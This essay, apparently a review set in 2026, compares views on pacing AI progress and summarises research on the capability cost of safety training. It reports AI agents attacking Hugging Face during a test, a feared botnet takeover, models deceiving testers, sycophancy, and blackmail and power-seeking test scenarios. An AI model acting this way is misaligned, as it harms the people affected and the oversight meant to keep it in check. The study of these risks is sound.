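Kapoor and colleagues think both extremes neglect such questions. Critics of the industry who mainly want to slow capability down don't ask them, while people who defend existing institutions can block improvements. As examples, they mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object to relying on it as the main defence.

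They would put much more effort into resilience, which means being able to adapt to harms nobody foresaw instead of trying to prevent them all. Alignment is only one of the defences they favour, and they consider resilience the most neglected. Against an engineered disease, for example, resilience might include monitoring for outbreaks and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Both would help whichever model the attacker had used, and even if the disease turned out to be natural.

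Past predictions support them, since general preparedness is useful even when forecasts are wrong. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by September 2025. Few observers expected flattering chatbots to harm some users' mental health, as they did.

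Their reason for giving alignment less weight is more doubtful. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements resolved the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices about how to use the technology, which no single measurement can resolve. This makes it less likely that we will soon learn from research whether to worry, though it doesn't show that the risk is large.

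### Where the two views conflict

Amodei thinks the danger of AI depends largely on its developers and on the governments and publics that oversee them. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on developers. The race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to stay in the lead, but a lead of a few months matters little if society takes decades to absorb the technology. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat how fast capabilities advance as a secondary concern. Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years as an example of the habit of ignoring bottlenecks.

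Each side could cite the Mythos delay. While Anthropic held the models back from the public, it gave them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Withholding Mythos could therefore keep this capability from attackers only for a while. Much of the benefit depended on how many flaws the defenders fixed in that time, which is an argument for resilience. But the defenders had that time only because a lab was ahead and chose to wait, which supports the other side.

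The attack on Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a cybersecurity test, when no customer was using them. One could reply that running an agent in a test is a kind of deployment, but then deployment begins inside the lab, and the lab's own practices matter about as much as Amodei says.

### If AI does more of the work

The speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe come mostly from people, who have to write the software, change their habits and reorganize their workplaces. The main objection to their view is that AI may take over some of this work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they could be completely right about slow adoption, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. Electricity took decades to change factories, but people had to redesign those factories themselves. Earlier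 technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI can increasingly come up with ideas too.

Software already gives some support to this objection. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that turning AI methods into products still required a great deal of manual coding, citing social media recommendation systems with around a million lines of code. According to the reply, about a year later some companies were writing very little code by hand, and AI had written about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. So AI has relaxed at least one of the speed limits. It could also speed up adoption if new companies that rely mostly on AI replace old ones that are slow to change.

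Narayanan has become more cautious about how far the framework extends. In September 2025 he and Kapoor said it would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he says it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He still thinks no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

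The evidence is mixed on how close this is. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them, which suggests that AI could not yet do open-ended research. But Calvin's list includes the figure that Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, and NPR reports that an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had alarmed people in the field.

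Automation would remove some bottlenecks more than others. A lab can automate its own research and a criminal can use AI without outside approval, but a hospital still has to wait for clinical trials. Slow institutions would therefore delay the benefits of AI more than the harms. They would also delay resilience to those harms, because governments, hospitals and companies have to build most of it.

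## The case for slowing capability progress on purpose

Some people who worry about catastrophe agree with critics that safety slows AI down. They think companies should sometimes slow down on purpose, because a dangerous capability could arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

Carlsmith (2026) gives a careful version of this argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. He distinguishes three things people need to develop advanced AI safely. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it.

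A lab can evaluate a risk well without knowing how to prevent it or being willing to hold back. Suppose a lab correctly predicts that its next model will deceive its testers. It may not know how to prevent the deception, and it may train the model anyway because a rival is two months behind.

Restraint matters because developers need time at each stage to learn how to make the next stage safe before they build it. Carlsmith hopes AI will do much of this research, since human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but AIs would need time for it too. He says "our plan is to die" is in effect the position of people who oppose slowing down while admitting that humanity might have to do so to survive.

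That won't trouble Pinker, who doesn't think such scenarios are realistic. Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes" should appeal to more people, because it only requires being able to slow down if the evidence gets worse. Having that ability is a much smaller sacrifice than using it. But people who share Petti's fear of monopoly have reason to ask who would control the brakes.

### From a petition to a plan

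On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, or brakes in Carlsmith's terms, but did not ask any company to slow down.

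Amodei went further on September 12. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the growth of capabilities, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

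He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, as Anthropic was already promising to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

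On November 30 he published a second essay, with five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, or even an internal training run, that presents an unacceptable risk.
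3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

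In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) says that the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, comes close to a licence to train. Amodei had also considered capping the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old scaling policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A law based on thresholds would give every company the same reason, so it would depend heavily on outside testers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, favours computing caps. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested decisions about which models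 to block.

Anthropic also announced voluntary steps. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security teams can still use the model during those two weeks. Such a rule could do more for safety than its 14-day length suggests, because it gives safety work first use of the new model.

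### Pacing, a pause and a permanent halt

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing to develop AI faster when security and resilience are adequate and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Other proposals are to pause capabilities research and resume it later, or to halt it permanently.

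Amodei favours pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. OpenAI's leaders also favour a form of pacing. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Unlike Amodei, they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

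Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then seek an international agreement to slow down. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a ban, even if permanent, could still leave human researchers free to improve AI. Even Alexander considers a permanent halt to all smarter-than-human AI a last resort.

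Leicht thinks stopping and then restarting from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers the idea of pacing, but complains that no one knows what it means in practice. This makes the apparent agreement among the companies less impressive, because a chief executive can support "pacing" without accepting any particular delay.

### Does time turn into safety?

Amodei thinks the first proposals for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes another year or two before models reach critical capability levels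 could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

This is a good answer for alignment research but a weaker one for government. In 2023, legislators could have begun writing rules, and engineers could have begun designing ways to verify an agreement between countries, without needing a model capable of deception. Three years later, "Pacing the Frontier" was still calling for such verification tools, which suggests that time can be wasted even when there is useful work to do.

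Amodei says Anthropic's own delay helped the company move staff into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others. This is evidence that slowing down frees people for safety work. But the number of issues doesn't measure how serious they were, and none of this shows that anyone is closer to aligning a superintelligent system. Anthropic's own models also found many of the issues, so capability progress contributed to the security work.

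Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If the missing work would take one or two years, a modest slowdown could be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, Amodei's plan would help, but the dangerous systems would still arrive too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

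Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week delay of a large training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because its researchers continue to improve the methods they will use in that run. Carlsmith worries that restraint can create an "overhang," in which progress accumulates during the slowdown and then reaches a society that hasn't adapted to it.

### Rivals and China

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but anyone who does so alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February for that reason.

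Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. There is little evidence that rivals will match it. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but it did so after a security failure of its own. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Self-improvement is the process that Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow.

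China is a harder problem for a long slowdown. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of it, so a slowdown that gained "an extra year or two" could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down. He wants both cooperation with China and tighter controls on chip exports to it, though the controls may make cooperation harder to get. The essay *America First* questions whether the United States needs an agreement at all, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. But a trailing country can still produce a dangerous model. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

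Carlsmith thinks the chip supply chain would help anyone trying to enforce restraint, because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a dangerous model every year. After four years, a hidden data centre with one-sixteenth of the computing power needed today would be big enough, so an agreement that depended on counting chips would get weaker as research continued.

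An agreement that allows careful progress is also harder to design than one that bans all progress. Inspectors from several countries would have to judge whether a new model was safe enough, and Carlsmith thinks they would struggle to do this without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Governments might solve this problem by bringing AI development into one international project, but that would concentrate power, one of his main worries about restraint. He also fears that badly designed restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

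The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies cannot contain risks as large as those Amodei describes. It wants a United Nations process on verification and a larger role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. These changes would make any agreement more legitimate but probably slower to reach, and Amodei's worst forecast was for the next 6 to 12 months.

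### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He noted in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise any that hindered the company.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators without that backing would work beside much better-paid Anthropic employees and might eventually apply for jobs like theirs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before both collapsed.

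So far Anthropic's evaluators have not behaved like captured auditors. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). This was awkward for a company trying to calm fears of runaway progress. But it is only one finding, and Karpf is worried about what happens over years.

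The 14-day wait is better evidence for Karpf. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, yet his company chose only 14 for itself. Amodei could reply that competition keeps a company acting alone from waiting longer, which is why he wants a law. Both explanations imply that companies will not slow down enough voluntarily. Amodei's second essay also answers part of Karpf's objection, since a government agency, rather than Anthropic, could stop a training run.

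Karpf would still object to a chief executive drafting the law. Some critics go further and allege regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. A Daily Wire opinion article accused Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify regulations that would "cement the company's own market dominance".

Alexander replies that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and traces Amodei's warnings to 2013, before Amodei worked in the technology industry. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. Alexander also points to people who lost money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

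This refutes the claim that the fear was invented to sell AI, but it doesn't show that the rules would be fair. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms but makes it more expensive for them to catch up. But his proposal would let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and states could pass stricter laws. He also says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably not ask for these things.

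### What governments have done

In late September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making it legally binding. Better controls could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

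The administration had already forced companies to delay some models. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan reported that officials did this with few rules and little transparency. These cases show that the government can hold back a product quickly, but doing so does not stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

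The midterm elections have improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

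## Whether safety training makes models less capable

Pacing would slow AI down on purpose. Safety training might slow it down by accident, if a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests also gets worse at everything else. Researchers measure this loss, the alignment tax, by testing the same model twice. In words, the formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) is:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

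Both scores come from the same general tests. A positive tax means the model lost capability, and a negative one means it gained some.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that safety training nearly halved a model's average score on three benchmarks. They tested s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school mathematics contest), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Its average score fell from 63.4 percent to 32.5 percent after they trained it on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a brief refusal.

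tax = 63.4 − 32.5 = 30.9 points

The training did make the model safer, cutting the share of harmful answers on 1,000 harmful test questions from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent. But its average capability score fell below the 40.8 percent of its parent, an ordinary chat model, so it lost more than it had gained from learning to reason at length. When Huang and colleagues instead trained the model on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each answer, the score fell by only 7.1 points, but 30.8 percent of the answers were still harmful.

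### Why a tax can arise

Safety training changes weights that the model also needs for reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, describe the resulting conflict mathematically. At each training step, the program calculates which way to move the weights. Call the direction that improves safety *g*ₛ and the direction that improves reasoning *g*ᵣ. For a small step of size η, the reasoning lost to safety is about:

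loss ≈ −η (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ)

The expression in brackets is a dot product. It is positive when the two directions mostly align, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other, which is the only case where safety training reduces reasoning ability.

Suppose a toy model has two weights. Reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is −0.6, so each safety step makes reasoning somewhat worse. A developer can drop the conflicting part and move in the direction (0, 0.8) instead. To a first approximation, this leaves reasoning unchanged and keeps 64 percent of the safety improvement. Sun and colleagues use the same method on models with billions of weights.

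The order of training matters too. Huang and colleagues trained the model first to reason and then to refuse. The second stage contained only harmful requests and refusals, so nothing in it rewarded the model for retaining its mathematical ability.

In the brief version of the refusals, the model's "thinking" is always the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" Training on that sentence 5,000 times (1,000 examples, five passes) could easily have taught the model to stop thinking early as well as to refuse.

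Training on longer, more careful safety answers can also make a model less capable if a different model wrote them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that this is the main cause of the safety tax, because the model is then trained to write in an unfamiliar way as well as to be safe. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measured this unfamiliarity as perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for each next word. For one small model, perplexity was 7.35 on a dataset written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 1.55 on safety answers the small model had written itself.

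*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that imitation adjusts the model on every word of an answer, although only a few words determine whether the answer is safe. *SafeSteer* (2026) therefore adjusts the model only on those words. It needs only 100 harmful examples and reports minimal losses on five general benchmarks.

### The early history

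Xie and colleagues credit the first study of the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2021 that mild alignment methods did not make large models perform worse. In 2022, people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training data.

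In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback made small models less capable but generally improved models with 13 and 52 billion weights. Lin and colleagues later treated such losses in capability as a form of forgetting, and reduced them by averaging a model's weights from before and after the training.

Much of this early training taught models to be helpful, which can also reduce their general capability. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on people's preferences for helpful answers. The model's average on five general benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 71.5, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.9 to 76.3. Training on a random part of the data kept most of the improvement in helpfulness (3.2 points out of 3.8) and lowered general capability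 by only 2.1 points.

A lab unconcerned about catastrophe would still want a helpful assistant, and it would still have to keep the model from forgetting things while training it to be one. Critics who attribute the whole alignment tax to safety therefore overstate safety's share.

### Better data and gentler training

Huang and colleagues found similar damage from the brief refusals in two more reasoning models with the same parent, each of which lost about 15 points on GPQA. When trained on SafeChain instead, the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point but became only a little safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, which puts a developer with that result far inside the trade-off curve.

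In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on the quality of the examples. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each one by reasoning through a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results, and the team chose a varied set of 1,000 from those with perfect scores.

After training on this set, five distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights became 40 points safer on average and lost 1.1 points on reasoning. The model with 7 billion weights lost 3.0 points on reasoning, while the one with 32 billion gained 1.3. Such small changes in reasoning scores are hard to tell from chance. AIME has only 30 problems, so one lucky or unlucky answer moves the average over five benchmarks by two-thirds of a point.

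Xie and colleagues tested their explanation by asking a model to restate the safety answers in its own words before training on them. Training on the original brief refusals lowered s1.1-7B's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Training on the restated answers lowered it only to 48.7 percent, and the model was nearly as safe as with the original refusals. In another test, using 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent as the share of restated examples rose from none to all. This is good evidence that unfamiliar wording causes much of the damage, although a loss of 9 points is still a lot.

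Lee and colleagues trained each model only on its own answers. They gave the model harmful requests, each with a note saying that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. A separate classifier removed any unsafe replies. They then trained the model on the remaining replies, with the note removed from the requests, and on its own answers to harmless requests. Across seven models of up to 8 billion weights, changes in reasoning scores ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 3.5, with an average gain of about 1.1. All seven models gave fewer harmful answers.

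Training Qwen3-1.7B on safety answers from another model of about the same size lowered its score by 22.6 points, so a small model's difficulty in learning from a larger one doesn't explain the loss.

Lee and colleagues also trained more gently. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests the brief refusals never cost more than 5 points, though they often bought less safety too. Xie and colleagues had a similar result in a side experiment. With a version of LoRA and restated answers, s1.1-7B rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2 percent, while its share of safe answers rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent. That is no tax at all. (The same gentle training on the original refusals changed almost nothing, good or bad.)

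### Training safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests, and problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, rather than a separate safety stage. For harmful requests, it rewards the model for reasoning about the danger, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice along with a refusal. When the safety and reasoning directions conflict, the method removes the conflicting part, as in the toy example.

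They say this effectively eliminates the tax, which is nearly true. Average general capability rose by 1.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 0.5 in one with 14 billion, but it fell by 0.7 in one with 7 billion. The 7-billion model dropped 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and it lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

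These losses are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which holds only to a first approximation and only for the reasoning tasks in the training mixture. The correction for conflicts did help. When Sun and colleagues turned it off, the MATH500 score of the model with 7 billion weights fell from 93.1 to 90.6.

The table compares each model with itself. The rows cannot be compared with one another because each team used its own benchmarks. The safety scores are percentages, and higher is safer.

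| Source | Model | Safety training | Reasoning or general score | Change | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Brief refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | −30.9 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | −7.1 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | STAR-1 | 60.4 → 57.4 | −3.0 | 45.4 → 93.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-Distill 32B | STAR-1 | 74.8 → 76.1 | +1.3 | 68.4 → 96.1 |
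| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Model's own answers | 45.0 → 44.0 | −1.0 | 37.4 → 62.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Model's own answers | 74.5 → 77.2 | +2.7 | 70.2 → 94.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Brief refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | −39.3 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Same refusals, restated | 57.8 → 48.7 | −9.1 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | −0.7 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
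| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 671B | SAVeR² | 86.6 → 85.3 (MMLU only) | −1.3 | 94.6 → 98.8 |

Careful safety training usually changes a model's scores by no more than about 3 points in either direction. The enormous losses come from crude training that no serious developer would use in a released product. Either extreme is therefore misleading if quoted alone, whether it is the seventh row, which suggests that safety training ruins models, or the sixth, which suggests that it does no harm to capability.

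Measured losses in capability vary even when teams use the same safety dataset. Three of these teams trained the same distilled 7-billion-weight model on the STAR-1 data. The dataset's creators measured a loss of 3.0 points, Lee and colleagues 1.0, and Sun and colleagues 4.0. Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points when they used the data on s1.1-7B, but their training steps were five times as large as the creators'. Each team was also promoting its own method, and people tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

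### Reasoning training makes models less safe

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. The parent model of s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the test questions used by Huang and colleagues. After other researchers trained it to reason, producing s1.1-32B, it gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent. The rates for two other reasoning models with the same parent were 50.7 and 29.5 percent, and the models that had gained most on GPQA gave harmful answers most often. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models in the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families had also become less harmless, as well as less helpful.

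*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that further training inherently erodes a model's alignment, even if the data contain nothing harmful. Early updates may leave the safety-related weights alone, but the best direction for the new task changes as training goes on, and later updates can alter those weights. If this is right, developers can't solve the problem just by filtering their data.

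Reasoning models can still be very safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. Li and colleagues think the ability to reflect on a request helps. They also found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the same models before distillation. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model apply its safety training, but that developers weaken this training if they teach reasoning and neglect safety.

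Restoring safe behavior may take very little training. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten STAR-1 examples, and its share of safe answers rose from 38.3 to 98.2 percent, although it also began to refuse many harmless requests. Ten examples can't have taught the model what is harmful, so it must have known already. This fits what *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, the idea that some training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge. That would explain why careful safety training reduces capability so little and why later training undoes it so easily.

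All this complicates the idea of a tax. The formula compares the final model with the model before safety training, as if a lab could have used the earlier one instead. But in the first example, the earlier model gave harmful answers to most of the harmful questions, so few companies could sell it to the public. Part of the tax comes from repairing damage that capability training did, and a lab has to repeat those repairs as it adds more capability.

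### From small open models to the frontier

Nearly all these experiments use open models with no more than 32 billion weights. The researchers added safety training to a finished model, usually by having it imitate examples. Large developers have more data and can train for several goals at once. DeepSeek's final stage of training for R1, for instance, aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and better reasoning together. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of this and warn that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

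The work on DeepSeek-R1 by Sun and colleagues comes closest to frontier practice, and it found a small loss in capability. Being larger may help a model, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, but it doesn't protect the model from bad training. The model that lost 31 points had 32 billion weights, the same number as the one that gained 1.3 points.

Frontier labs generally publish scores for the finished model but not for the same model just before safety training, so outsiders can't calculate the tax for Claude or GPT-6. They can make a rough estimate for models whose weights they can download. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) takes four models with between 27 and 72 billion weights and removes the internal direction that produces refusals. The difference between the two versions shows how much refusing reduces performance. But if safety training had overwritten some of a model's mathematical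 ability, removing the refusals wouldn't restore it, so this method could miss the kind of loss that Huang and colleagues found.

The experiments are also weak evidence about worst-case safety. The STAR-1 data cover eight categories, including harassment, self-harm, privacy and copyright. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the "harmful" answer is a correct translation of an English swear word into Spanish. Teaching a model to withhold the details of growing a pathogen might also make it worse at some legitimate biology, and a mathematics benchmark would not detect that. The loss of capability from training for worst-case safety could be larger or smaller than the figures in the table.

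Benchmark scores also don't capture quality, as InstructGPT shows. EvalSafetyGap sensibly recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and performance together, without assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A claim that a model became safer without losing capability is only as reliable as the safety score behind it. Ren and colleagues warned about safetywashing, or presenting capability as safety, and many benchmarks besides MT-Bench make it possible. Two examples are ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Their correlations with general capability were 82.2 and 81.2 percent, about as high as the 81.5 percent correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests.

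Tests of behaviour gave very different results, suggesting that models do not automatically become safer as they become more capable. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −66.8 percent between capability and avoiding this. They also behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player can lie and seize power.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only a 20.1 percent correlation. They also found that this error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models, which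 have not had post-training. Post-training seems to have made the models' confidence less reliable, a loss of quality that an ordinary accuracy test would not detect.

Safety training can raise a model's score on a benchmark that correlates with capability without making the model more capable overall. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gave four small models safety training and then tested them on TruthfulQA and four general benchmarks. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, while the general scores moved by less than 4 points in either direction. A high correlation between TruthfulQA and general scores across models therefore doesn't prove that a safety method only adds capability.

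In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds for AI agents. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. More capable models tended to be better at completing ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60). But capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (+0.08). In fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse (−0.44).

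That last result sounds alarming, but it became much weaker when the team added newer models. Across 40 models the correlation was only −0.16, with large uncertainty. In an earlier analysis of seven models, those that refused harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Anyone who finds a link between safety and capability in a handful of models should probably test more models before treating it as a general rule.

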